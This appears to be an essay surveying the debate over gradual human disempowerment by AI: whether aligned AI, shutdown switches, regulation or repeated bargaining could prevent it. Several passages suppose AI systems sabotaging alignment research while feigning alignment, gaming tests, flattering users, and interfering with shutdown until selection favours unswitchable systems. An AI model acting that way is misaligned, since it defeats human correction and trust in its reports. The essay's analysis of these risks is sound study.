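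Sahoo's example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models, some of which imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. But Sydney doesn't meet the last part of Sahoo's definition, because people noticed it almost immediately and found it alarming, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to suppress it. A real case of capture would be harder to spot, which also makes the theory hard to test, since its supporters could count a lack of complaints as evidence for it.

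### How a loss in one area spreads

The economy, the state and culture could still protect people by restraining one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can influence one another harmfully just as easily. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes. Protecting people in one area can also weaken their position in another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become more dependent on it even as it depends less on them. If it also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read.

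Davidson asked why the three areas, which are in fairly good shape now, would not keep each other that way. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the feedback could easily go in either direction. The disagreement is partly about size as well as direction, which a simple sum can show. Suppose an initial shock costs people an amount *d* of influence, and each trip around the loop adds a further loss equal to *g* times the previous one. If *g* is between −1 and 1, then

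total loss = *d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *g*)

An initial loss of 10 points out of 100 grows to a total of 20 points if *g* is 0.5 and 50 points if it is 0.8, so losses can reinforce one another without ending in disempowerment. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. If people push back, *g* can be negative, and at −0.5 the total loss is less than 7 points. Nobody has measured *g*, and it would probably change over time.

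A hypothetical country has a law that a person must review every insurance claim a company refuses. A loop could begin there as follows:

1. **Profits.** An insurer has AI decide its claims and dismisses most of its claims staff, which cuts its costs. Customers could boycott it, if they knew how it made decisions and a rival charged about the same. The staff could strike, but only before the company replaced them.
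2. **Lobbying.** The insurer spends some of the savings on a campaign to repeal the review law. Unions and patients' groups can campaign against it, though the union has just lost many of its members.
3. **Law.** The legislature repeals the law. A vote could do the most good here, because an election can remove the legislators who support repeal, and a law that binds every insurer puts none of them at a disadvantage. A court could also strike down the repeal if the constitution guarantees a human hearing.
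4. **Public opinion.** Most customers now receive their money within minutes and like the new system. Those whose claims it wrongly refuses are scattered and may not find one another, especially if the platforms they use belong to companies that sell AI. A lawsuit that made the insurer's records public could still change people's minds.
5. **Further replacement.** Hospitals and welfare offices copy the insurer, since the law now allows it and the public approves. Some of the money they save pays for the next campaign.

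The boycott is the weakest of these defences, since it affects one company at a time and depends on customers having money and alternatives. A vote or a court ruling can stop the whole loop, but both become less reliable with each round. Voters may learn about the issue mainly from AI systems that the companies run, and a court needs officials who will enforce its rulings.

The history of tobacco is more encouraging than Kulveit and colleagues' use of it suggests. Lawsuits and legislation eventually broke the industry's hold in many countries, and the proportion of American adults who smoke has fallen by well over half since the 1960s. But this took decades, and the doctors, lawyers and officials who achieved it held positions the industry could not abolish.

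### Conflict, backlash and uneven adoption

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people would not accept this so quietly. Jedlička criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, who describes a slower path to catastrophe that ends in a collapse, for treating technology as if it developed by its own logic. In Jedlička's view, both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

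Jedlička disputes the assumption that AI will keep advancing whatever happens to the society around it. Chip factories, power grids and investors all need a functioning society, so a decaying one might stop producing better AI before it lost control of the AI it had. This is a serious problem for Kasirzadeh's account, in which institutions break down, but less of a problem for that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which institutions keep working while people lose their influence. The objection would apply to the latter account only if people deliberately disrupted AI development.

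Jedlička thinks people whose livelihoods are threatened by AI might resist it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to restrict the use of AI, and other opponents have tried hunger strikes and corrupting AI training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine breakers were. Jedlička imagines society splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost their livelihoods to it.

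Jedlička acknowledges that the machine breakers had little lasting effect. Duvenaud also expects unrest, but thinks it would speed up disempowerment. He told Wiblin that if 30 or 40% of people had no job and could spend their days blocking roads, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. Jedlička partly agrees, noting that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Conflict therefore makes the future harder to predict, but not necessarily safer.

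Jedlička's point about differences between countries is a stronger objection to the original argument. Early choices can last a long time, as when a British law of 1846 settled the width of the country's railway tracks. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently, and Jedlička expects AI to spread through them at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues call the disempowerment they fear "global and permanent", but they say much more about why it would spread within a country than about why it would reach every country. A country that kept people in its courts and army could show others that this was possible, provided it could withstand competition from countries that did not.

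People may also react to AI before it is advanced enough to disempower them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, whether or not anyone has built it. A prediction of disempowerment could then frighten people into preventing it.

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, regulation and revolution, and who believe it is still possible to intervene. They explain why each defence might weaken or backfire, but neither they nor Jedlička say when one would succeed. Jedlička also doesn't estimate how likely the various futures are. The critique makes a smooth, uniform slide into disempowerment look unlikely, and it gives good reason to doubt that the loss would be global. But it doesn't refute the basic mechanism, because a backlash relies on the leverage that people have while institutions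 need them.

The timing of the backlash is therefore crucial. Protesters have a fair chance of changing what happens if they face human soldiers and their employers still need them back at work. But Jedlička also finds it quite imaginable that disempowerment could continue gradually for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and by then the human soldiers and the jobs might be gone.

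## Whether aligned AI would prevent the loss

Anyone with an AI system that reliably did what they wanted could ask it whether they were losing power and how to stop it. The main dispute about gradual disempowerment is whether this would be enough to prevent it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with "a given user and developer". Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment would be an existential problem if alignment were solved.

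### The case that alignment is enough

Greenblatt argued this in online exchanges with the 2025 paper's authors. The argument assumes that developers have solved single-single alignment and that aligned systems cost little more to build and run than unaligned ones, a difference researchers call the alignment tax. Duvenaud thought the paper had failed to answer this obvious objection directly, and agreed that the objection might be right.

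Greenblatt expects people who own or run organisations to ask AI systems where different arrangements would lead, and to reject any that would leave people powerless. Self-interest would be enough, without generosity or cooperation, because shareholders, board members and ministers all want to keep their own positions. They could even let AI make every decision, because Greenblatt cares about "who ultimately gets to spend the profits". A few organisations might still end up with an arrangement that leaves people powerless, but other people's AI advisers would notice and the courts could intervene.

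Honest advice could have helped the packing-plant town. When the manager first proposed replacing the packing line, an adviser could have warned residents that they would have less leverage over the plant once it no longer needed their labor. They could then have demanded a binding limit on its water use while they could still strike.

Greenblatt claims only that some people would keep their influence, not that most would. They could cheaply keep everyone else alive, since feeding all of humanity costs about 1% of world output today and would cost a smaller share of a richer economy. Another participant objected that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take more like 100% of today's output. Greenblatt replied that the point was only about physical survival, and added, "I don't think the typical person should find this reassuring".

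### Copying a rival's strategy

Advice is not much use if people can only give up control or lose to someone who already has. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* gives a reason to think people could avoid that choice. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

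Christiano imagines an unaligned AI that controls 1% of the world's resources while people control 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that if the people divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group would end up with as much influence as the AI, so together they would keep 99%. Aligned AI could make the groups that capable by working out the unaligned AI's strategy and doing the equivalent for its owners.

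The symmetry breaks down if people spend their resources on other things. If they put only a tenth into influencing the future and the AI puts in everything, the AI's share of influence becomes

1 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, and one that a majority could partly recover by taxing savers. But it happens only once if the tenth that people set aside then grows as fast as the AI's resources. If people draw on it every year, their share keeps shrinking.

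An unaligned AI also has the advantage of knowing exactly what it wants. A system that cares only about paperclips can put everything into steel mills, while people who haven't decided what they want from the next thousand years need resources they can use in many ways. Christiano's assumption requires that people can turn a good plan for making paperclips into a good plan for gaining flexible resources. One reader doubted that people could do this with strategies too complicated for them to understand if their AI had to respect their wishes from moment to moment.

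A minority that is outvoted cannot fix this by copying the majority's strategy. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson imagines a small group who see clearly what is happening and invest well enough to keep their 1% of the world's wealth. If everyone then votes on how to use the resources of space, the group loses.

Greenblatt's disagreement with one defender of the paper was largely about the alignment tax. The defender imagined two teams of people and AI systems, of which only the stronger survives the week. Team A tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive, with no person in charge of it. Greenblatt answered that an aligned AI could seek power for B just as A's does for A, while deferring to B's people about how to use that power. Keeping people in charge would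 then put B at almost no disadvantage.

If alignment is still unsolved, B has to pause to work on it. In Greenblatt's example, B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, and B spends one month on alignment with a 50% chance of success. B wins only if its lead was more than a month and the work succeeds:

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Without the pause, B's chance would have been 1/2. Greenblatt expects B to take this large loss only once, and thought the other side was assuming losses that never end.

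The defender had given an example of how the risk could recur even with an AI that obeys its user. The AI offers to build a successor that will win the competition if it is aligned, but the chance of that is only 90%. A user who is afraid of losing accepts. If users accept such an offer ten times in a row, and the risks are independent, the chance that every successor is aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So Greenblatt's case depends on each generation of AI making the next one easier to trust.

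### Whose wishes the AI follows

Strategy-stealing protects whoever the AI works for. One of the paper's authors replied to Greenblatt that companies, governments and other organisations develop and deploy most AI. These organisations try to preserve themselves, and the author thinks they serve people much less well than they appear to. AI that served them faithfully could therefore disempower people. The author doubted that today's systems are aligned with individuals at all, or that anyone is seriously trying to make them so.

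Duvenaud describes a government that starts using a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want its basic instructions to put world peace first, while others want them to put domestic interests first, so the AI gets a muddled mixture of the two. Factions compete to edit the instructions, until the AI mainly serves the growth of one power structure and most citizens have no say.

Greenblatt concedes that people would be in trouble if every AI served something like a charity's mission statement. But a company exists to benefit its shareholders, and they would not benefit if they ended up dead or powerless. Greenblatt thinks almost all leaders would be too savvy to put an AI in charge that pursued their organisation's mission instead of answering to them.

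The argument is older than the 2025 paper. In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, in which automated companies gradually stop benefiting people, who realise this only when it is too late to stop the companies. One reader asked what an aligned chief executive would be deciding while this happened. A reply described an automated chief executive whose board tells it to go much faster. It obeys, making more and more trade-offs that the board wishes were unnecessary. The board accepts this because other boards are doing the same, though they would all prefer to slow down together.

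The author who replied to Greenblatt also questioned how much human leaders direct their organisations today. Chief executives and prime ministers pursue some aims of their own, but they also respond to outside pressure, avoid obvious harm to the people they are meant to serve, and do what keeps the organisation strong. In return they receive status, money and some of the organisation's power. Most of this bargain is unconscious, so a leader can sincerely believe that what is good for the company is good. Such a leader might ask an AI adviser how the company can grow and never ask whether people will still control it in thirty years.

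Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before their organisations deluded them. The founders of several large technology companies hold special shares that let them outvote other owners, so at least some leaders guard their personal control closely. But these founders are guarding against other people, and may be less alert to an AI system that keeps making them richer. The reply about institutions is strongest for large bureaucracies, where no one has control comparable to a founder's.

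### Advice that people would have to want

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued both sides in one comment. His optimistic argument, which is close to Greenblatt's view, is that people don't want bad things to happen, so if an AI predicts one, they will ask what they can do about it. His pessimistic argument, which he calls a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", is that if people lack wisdom, an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences will not supply it.

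Byrnes thinks a user could end up miserable or dead even if the AI did what the user wanted, because a person's wishes can conflict. A mayor may want the town to remain independent in twenty years and also want to avoid offending the plant's owners this week. An AI that helps with this week's wish is still following the mayor's preferences, though the mayor may regret it later. The AI could also influence which wish the mayor acts on by saying more about one consequence than the other.

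Developers could instead build an AI that gives priority to the wishes people would endorse after careful thought. But the developers would then have to supply the wisdom, and they may not have much of it either. An AI designed to make people wiser would also be steering them, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them in control. Byrnes did not settle the question. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* added that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them, which suggests that a lack of good advice is not always the problem.

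Some people might understand the warning and accept the loss. One of the paper's authors told Davidson that a leader could knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI do as it pleased with what was left. Davidson answered that the leader could hand over to an AI that represented their interests, so the scenario still depended on the AI being misaligned. The author disagreed, saying that people can face real trade-offs between their short-term and long-term aims.

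Honest advice might also be hard to buy. In Davidson's attempt to argue the opposing case, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, and companies stop offering systems that give unwelcome warnings. The companies also deny this to themselves, so even their owners and staff have no honest adviser. Davidson doubts that it would go this far, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and this honesty may carry over to other questions. Employees would also have strong reasons to want an honest version for their own use.

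An adviser that obeys the law might also be unable to help its user carry out some reforms. The author who replied to Greenblatt imagined an AI telling its user that avoiding disempowerment would require massive reform of the government. The AI then declines to say how to destabilise the government, since this would be illegal and overseers loyal to the government are watching it, and offers some mental health advice instead. This is less of a problem than the joke suggests in a democracy, where an AI can legally help someone run for office, sue a ministry or campaign for a new constitution. In a dictatorship, the user might have no lawful way to bring about the reform.

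### A representative for everyone

Kulveit tested the optimistic case with a thought experiment in which every person has an AI representative aligned with them personally. He and his colleagues recommend something similar, and he thinks it would help but doesn't think it would solve the problem. He supposes, for illustration, that individuals have 60% of the influence in today's world, companies 20% and states 20%, and asks whether the companies and states would get representatives too. It would be strange if they didn't, given how much they spend on AI, and they could pay for better ones.

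Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but the company still relies on human thinking, so one clever person can outwit it. Kulveit would expect a cheap personal model to lose to the best model a company can buy. Companies might also gain more from AI than individuals would. Their thinking is now spread across many employees who misunderstand each other and forget things. Many copies of an AI could share information easily and work towards the same goal, while AIs representing different individuals would have different goals.

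A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI representative multiplies the influence its client already has, and people who ignore their representative's advice end up with no influence. The figures are invented, except for the starting point, which is Kulveit's.

| Situation | Individuals' share of influence |
|---|---|
| Everyone has an equally good representative and follows its advice | 60% |
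| Companies and states have representatives twice as effective | 43% |
| Half of individuals ignore the advice | 43% |
| Both of these happen | 27% |

None of these changes alone would take away everyone's influence. That would require the gap between representatives to keep growing, or individuals to keep losing influence in some other way. The calculation also counts a company's influence as separate from its owners' influence, which Greenblatt disputes. If shareholders do direct companies and voters do direct states, the other 40% also belongs to people.

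Another participant used strategy-stealing to answer the worry about people who ignore advice. If only 1% of people listened, humanity's influence might fall a hundredfold, but those people could keep the remaining influence and help others listen. For the other 99%, this would look much like disempowerment.

One commenter would avoid unequal access by having the government give every citizen an AI representative of equal ability. The representatives would debate under fixed rules, in a legislature as large as the population, and private competition between them would be illegal. Such a system would depend heavily on the state that ran it. Kulveit also thinks people would need a state committed to empowering its citizens, and such a state is among the things gradual disempowerment would undermine.

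Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, relies more on competition. The "intelligence curse" is states' loss of interest in citizens they no longer need. The law would require AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models, including the ability to retrain them. Those firms could compete to align the models with different users, without the security risks of letting anyone download the models. A customer who didn't trust a company to align its own model could pay another firm to do it. This would answer Davidson's worry about flattery as long as some customers still wanted honesty, but it would not give poor customers models as capable as those of rich customers.

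Good representatives would also have to bargain with one another. Duvenaud doesn't know whether collective action problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. In one example, several local governments in an arms race each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to commit irrevocably to a tough position first. The less sophisticated ones might refuse any complicated deal in case it eventually left their side powerless. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money, so there is little evidence either way.

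### Whether partly aligned AI could last

Gradual disempowerment is most distinct from a takeover when AI systems are aligned well enough not to seize power, but not well enough to look after people's interests. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that this middle level of alignment is stable. In the years when people were losing influence, millions of superintelligent systems could be working on alignment, each thinking over a hundred times faster than a person. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make still more progress. If they weren't aligned well enough and people failed to notice, the most likely reason would be that the systems were sabotaging the work and pretending to be aligned, in which case the danger would be an ordinary takeover.

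Davidson admits that the middle level might persist in some cases. AI systems might care only about scoring well on each task, and so neither try to solve alignment nor stop people from solving it. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this, though they might not be able to correct it. Developers might also learn how to align AI with human interests and choose not to.

Davidson describes one such future. About twenty leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. To keep up, people have to use superintelligent systems that give them a tiny amount of value and divert more than 99% of the resources to aims of their own. Alignment gets harder as AI becomes more intelligent, and a shrinking part of the economy works on it. Davidson finds this scenario coherent but unlikely. Davidson also thinks all of humanity could lose power even after alignment is solved, but guesses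 that this is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The instability argument is persuasive about defects that researchers can detect, but weaker where success is hard to measure, which was Christiano's concern in 2019. AI systems doing research that cared about their scores could do better on every test people had devised without improving how well an AI-run economy would serve people in thirty years. A participant in the exchange with Greenblatt made the related point that some misalignment might show up only over long periods, and people would meanwhile think the systems were perfectly aligned. Another replied that gradual progress can still be fast, and that AI might need only months or years to become reliable over almost any length of time.

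Davidson's argument doesn't apply if someone chooses the middle level deliberately. If a company could sell an honest AI adviser but earns more from a flattering one, or if a ministry wants AI that serves the ministry, research cannot change that choice. The argument therefore eases concern about technical failure much more than concern about developers aligning AI to the wrong person or institution.

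### AI that people can still switch off

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* (2025) asks whether humanity could still permanently lose its influence if developers settled for AI that people can always turn off. It is an interim summary by a scholar on a research training programme, whose mentors included Kulveit, Duvenaud and two of their co-authors on the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper. The summary defines a "shutdownable" system as one that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent shutdown. It assumes that the method for making AI shutdownable works on powerful systems, and that systems do at least roughly what their users want. Under these assumptions, people could have superhuman advisers that weren't scheming against them.

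Some of its eight pathways to permanent disempowerment depend on the people who hold the switch. Power could concentrate among the few people with access to one. They might then disable it because they believe AI systems have moral status, have become attached to them, or want to protect their values from their own later changes of mind. They might also disable it for fear that a hacker or a fellow board member would use it at the wrong moment.

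Some causes of the loss depend on the AI itself. A system that is indifferent to being shut down may still accidentally interfere with shutdown while pursuing some other goal. The systems that interfere most are the hardest to turn off, so they are the most likely to survive and be copied. Over many generations, this selection could produce AI that people cannot turn off, even though no system ever had the goal of resisting shutdown.

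The remaining pathways depend on the society around the switch. A legislature could give AI systems a right not to be shut down, or a culture largely produced by AI could persuade people that switching them off is wrong. Shutdown could also become too expensive. The council in the packing-plant town can turn off its planning system at any time, but it no longer has clerks, and the next town will still issue permits in an afternoon. If councils that turn off their systems lose businesses to councils that don't, nobody will use the switch, even though it still works.

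Several of these pathways end with a society losing the ability to turn AI off. The scenarios about cost and competition are more worrying for a plan that relies on shutdown, because in them the off switches still work but don't prevent the loss. Even so, the summary doesn't count the loss as permanent while people can still coordinate to use their switches.

The public may find it difficult to use an off switch. One commenter said that even today a majority of citizens can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre. Another replied that a large enough majority in the US Congress probably could, by passing a law. A switch therefore gives the public only as much control as its political institutions can exercise.

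### What "aligned" has to mean

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often use "aligned" to mean different things. Replying to Davidson, Kulveit said that gradual disempowerment does not depend on misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad". He agreed that it does depend on misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Davidson replied that even under the weaker definition, gradual disempowerment was much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

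| What an aligned AI does | What this leaves open | Which side it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when asked | Whether people can afford to ask, and can agree to | Kulveit's: people could lose their influence |
| Does what its developer or operator wants | Whose wishes count, and whether they are wise | Kulveit's: institutions could drift away from people |
| Pursues a particular person's long-term interests, advises them honestly and competes as well as any rival | How many people have one | Greenblatt's, about humanity as a whole; most people could still lose their influence |
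| Does what humanity would want after careful thought | Whether anyone can build it, and would choose to | Both: alignment would be enough |

Greenblatt's argument depends on AI being aligned in the third sense, and ordinary people would benefit only if nearly all of them had such an AI. Other definitions don't settle who would benefit. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, for example, has as one of its conditions that people can get a significant portion of superintelligence's benefits from some superintelligent systems, but it doesn't specify which people. Published plans rarely require alignment in the third sense. A lab could meet Bowman's standard or DeepMind's with AI that served only its largest customers.

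## Competitive pressure and whether any single plan can answer it

A lab could build AI that faithfully served all its users, and a government could promise to keep people in its courts, army and tax offices, but each would then take on a burden its rivals did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect the rivals to win, and the argument that no single plan can prevent gradual disempowerment depends on this expectation. The argument has four empirical premises, each of which may hold for some roles and not for others.

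| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Keeping a person in a role costs more, or works less well, than giving the role to AI | Roles in which people still add more than they cost |
| The difference is large enough for rivals who avoid it to displace those who bear it | Firms or states that keep people and hold their position for many years |
| This happens among firms, states, political parties and ideas at once | A level at which keeping people is an advantage |
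| A rule for one actor or one level fails, because pressure from the others undoes it | Rules that lasted although outsiders had good reason to undermine them |

If all four are true, a plan that binds only one actor or one level will fail.

### What it costs to keep people in charge

A participant in the online exchange with Greenblatt illustrated the first premise with numbers. Company A employs one person for $5,000 a month and five AI workers for another $5,000. Company B spends the same $10,000 on ten AI workers. If a person and an AI worker do the same amount of work, B produces ten units for every six of A's, at a 40% lower cost per unit. Investors back B, B cuts its prices, and A goes bankrupt even if its AI is perfectly aligned. To keep up, A's employee would have to do the work of five AI workers.

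This explains well why people would lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that they would lose control of companies. In a company C with a thousand AI workers and one human director on the same $5,000, the director would add half a per cent to costs, and few companies would go bankrupt over that. Greenblatt gave a similar answer.

The time a human director takes matters more than the director's salary. In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues expect slow human deliberation to become uncompetitive. They think companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind companies that let AI choose investments and suppliers, and may not survive. If C's director spends an hour reading each contract, the company can sign only about 160 a month, however many its AI workers could negotiate. They also cite a 2023 classification of AI risks by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell,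 in which automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they can close deals sooner. In that case, C would also lose trading partners because its director is slow.

But the director can keep the kind of control that Sienicki and Sienicki ask for without reading every contract. Setting targets in January and checking a sample of contracts in June hardly slows the company. So approving each decision puts people at a much greater competitive disadvantage than setting the overall direction does.

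That advantage may not last. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a loop in which an institution treats human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegates more to AI, which weakens people's ability to judge what the AI is doing. Their interventions then get steadily slower and worse, which makes further delegation look even more sensible. After five years of this, C's director might still check the usual sample of contracts but understand none of them.

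The law accounts for part of the cost of employing people. Employers have to pay at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, while few equivalent requirements apply to AI systems. A government could narrow that gap through taxation, but would find it harder to change what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. Skilled people then become scarce before the AI is ready to replace them.

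### The same pressure at several levels

A national law requiring a clerk to decide every planning application would stop the packing-plant town and its neighbour from competing on speed, since both would be equally slow. But the plant could still expand abroad, and the national government would be competing with governments without such a law.

Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that give AI more power to gain ground on countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation. They quote *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and co-authors argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

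Governments also have reasons to replace people with AI that are unrelated to rivalry with other states. An AI official that the government successfully controls does not take bribes, build an independent power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Even a government at peace with every other state might want such officials, so a truce between states would not remove this motive.

Political parties are a less convincing case. A party that settles its programme in long members' meetings could well lose to one whose AI tests a thousand messages overnight. But parties need votes, which gives them a reason to defend voters. One reader of the 2025 paper asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the state built gold statues to AI gods. Kulveit would probably answer that a culture made mostly by AI could change what voters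 want, but then competition between parties is not enough by itself, and the cultural part of the argument must also be true.

Competition between ideas is harder to regulate than the other kinds of competition, because nobody can sign an agreement on behalf of a fashion or an ideology. People who avoid AI when their friends and colleagues use it to communicate will miss conversations and news, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to miss more as more people use it.

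"Gradual Disempowerment" describes limits on AI, such as compulsory human oversight or a ban on AI owning assets, as mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence. Mowshowitz adds that governments would find it much harder to restrict the use of AI than to pause its development, because they would need far more intrusive controls over far more people.

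### Regulation and the small number of leaders

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that coordination would not be too hard. Governments can regulate companies, there are few big AI companies, only a few states lead in AI, and aligned AI would help people reach agreements.

Regulation is a strong answer to competitive pressure within one country. Regulators generally require two pilots in the cockpit of a large airliner. The second pilot is expensive, but no airline loses business by employing one, because its competitors have to do the same. The rule also works under international competition, because a country can refuse to let an unsafe foreign airline land. A country with a large market could likewise threaten to shut out foreign insurers or banks that had removed people from important decisions, though it could not keep out a rival's army as easily.

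Having only a few leading developers helps most with rules about developing AI. A few governments could limit the supply of chips, as in *AI 2040*. AI replaces people in millions of firms and offices, but most of these buy their AI from a few suppliers. Those suppliers could agree not to let their systems make the final decision in a court, for example, which would restrict every court at once. The restriction would hold until someone outside the agreement sold the same capability or released it for anyone to download.

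Davidson also tried to argue the opposite case. The elite who would have to agree includes hundreds of senior lab staff, officials and company owners, and a democracy's checks and balances make it harder for the country to commit. Many of these people might not feel threatened, because they would lose a future that seems remote rather than their lives. Davidson still expects power to be more concentrated than this, which would make agreement easier. But if it is easier because only a dozen people have to agree, the rest of humanity has no part in the agreement.

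Davidson's fallback has the same limitation. If the leaders could not agree, they could wait in bunkers, or as uploaded minds, while their AI delegates fought, and then control whatever the delegates won. Leaders might keep their influence this way, but it would not help people without powerful delegates.

### How repeated dealings can hold an agreement together

Davidson thinks the leaders would very likely face an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players meet repeatedly and can punish one another for cheating. Whether this helps them cooperate depends on the payoffs.

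Suppose two governments have promised each other to keep people in control of their armed forces and ministries. Each year, either can keep the promise or break it by handing control to AI. The table gives one government's payoff for the year.

| | The other keeps the promise | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the promise** | 3 | 0 |
| **Breaks it** | 5 | 1 |

If they met only once, each would do better by breaking the promise whatever the other did, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both would then get 1, although both could have had 3. The main payoffs are usually called *T* for the temptation to cheat (5), *R* for the reward of cooperating (3) and *P* for the punishment when both cheat (1).

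Now suppose they expect to meet every year, and each intends to keep the promise until the other breaks it and never to cooperate again after that. A discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the promise for ever is worth

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *δ*)

while breaking it now brings one good year followed by endless punishment:

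*T* + *δP* + *δ*²*P* + … = *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as long as

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs above, this threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a government that values next year at least half as much as this year has no reason to cheat. If a lead in AI becomes so valuable that *T* rises to 20, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. If keeping people in control is such a small disadvantage that cheating brings only 3.2, the threshold falls to about 0.09 and almost any government would cooperate. The size of that disadvantage therefore affects both how fast rivals displace one another and how easily they can agree not to.

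The discount factor also has to include the chance that the arrangement will still exist next year. A patient government that values next year at 95% of this one, and expects a 95% chance that the arrangement will survive, has a *δ* of about 0.90 and just passes the higher threshold. If that chance falls to 90%, *δ* is about 0.86 and the government cheats.

This assumes that each government sees a breach as soon as it happens. If a breach takes *n* years to notice, the government that cheats collects *T* in each of those years, and *δ*^*n* has to reach the threshold instead of *δ*.

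| What cheating brings | Lowest *δ* if the other notices after one year | Lowest *δ* if it takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| A small gain (*T* = 3.2) | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| A moderate lead (*T* = 5) | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| A very large lead (*T* = 20) | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| A permanent lead worth 5 every year | No value is high enough | No value is high enough |

The last row drops the other assumption, that both sides survive to play again on roughly equal terms. Even when *T* is 20, the formula applies only if the cheat's payoff falls back to 1 afterwards because the victim is still strong enough to retaliate. A decisive lead would leave nobody able to retaliate. If the winner then gets more than 3 every year, greater patience makes cheating more attractive.

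Broken promises about people's roles are particularly hard to detect. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but they would have to watch a ministry at work to know whether its officials were making decisions or only signing what an AI system had written. A general could formally keep a promise to approve every target while spending only seconds on each one.

Even when *δ* is high enough to sustain cooperation, repetition does not guarantee it. If each government expects the other to cheat every year, neither gains by holding back, so permanent racing is also stable. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyses AI development as a coordination failure, points out that leaders may see the loss of sovereignty or market position as certain and immediate, and the harm from racing as only possible and distant. Such leaders act as if *T* were large and *δ* small, whatever the true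 values.

The payoffs also apply only if each government would rather both kept people in control than both gave it up. A ruler who wants officials that never disobey may prefer that both give it up. For that ruler, *P* is greater than *R*, and repeating the game gives no reason to keep a promise to cooperate.

### Whether agreements get easier as everyone gets smarter

Duvenaud thinks the dispute depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, which he has left open. To explain his worry, he compares people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. But other humans and organisations work only for their own growth, and the representatives cannot always do business as freely as these rivals, so the monkeys' side becomes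 a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even the monkeys who own index funds eventually have to sell, and then go bankrupt paying rent.

The comparison assumes that loyal representatives work under a lasting handicap, which Greenblatt disputes. But it shows that better advice for everyone is not enough if the interests competing with people's also get better at competing.

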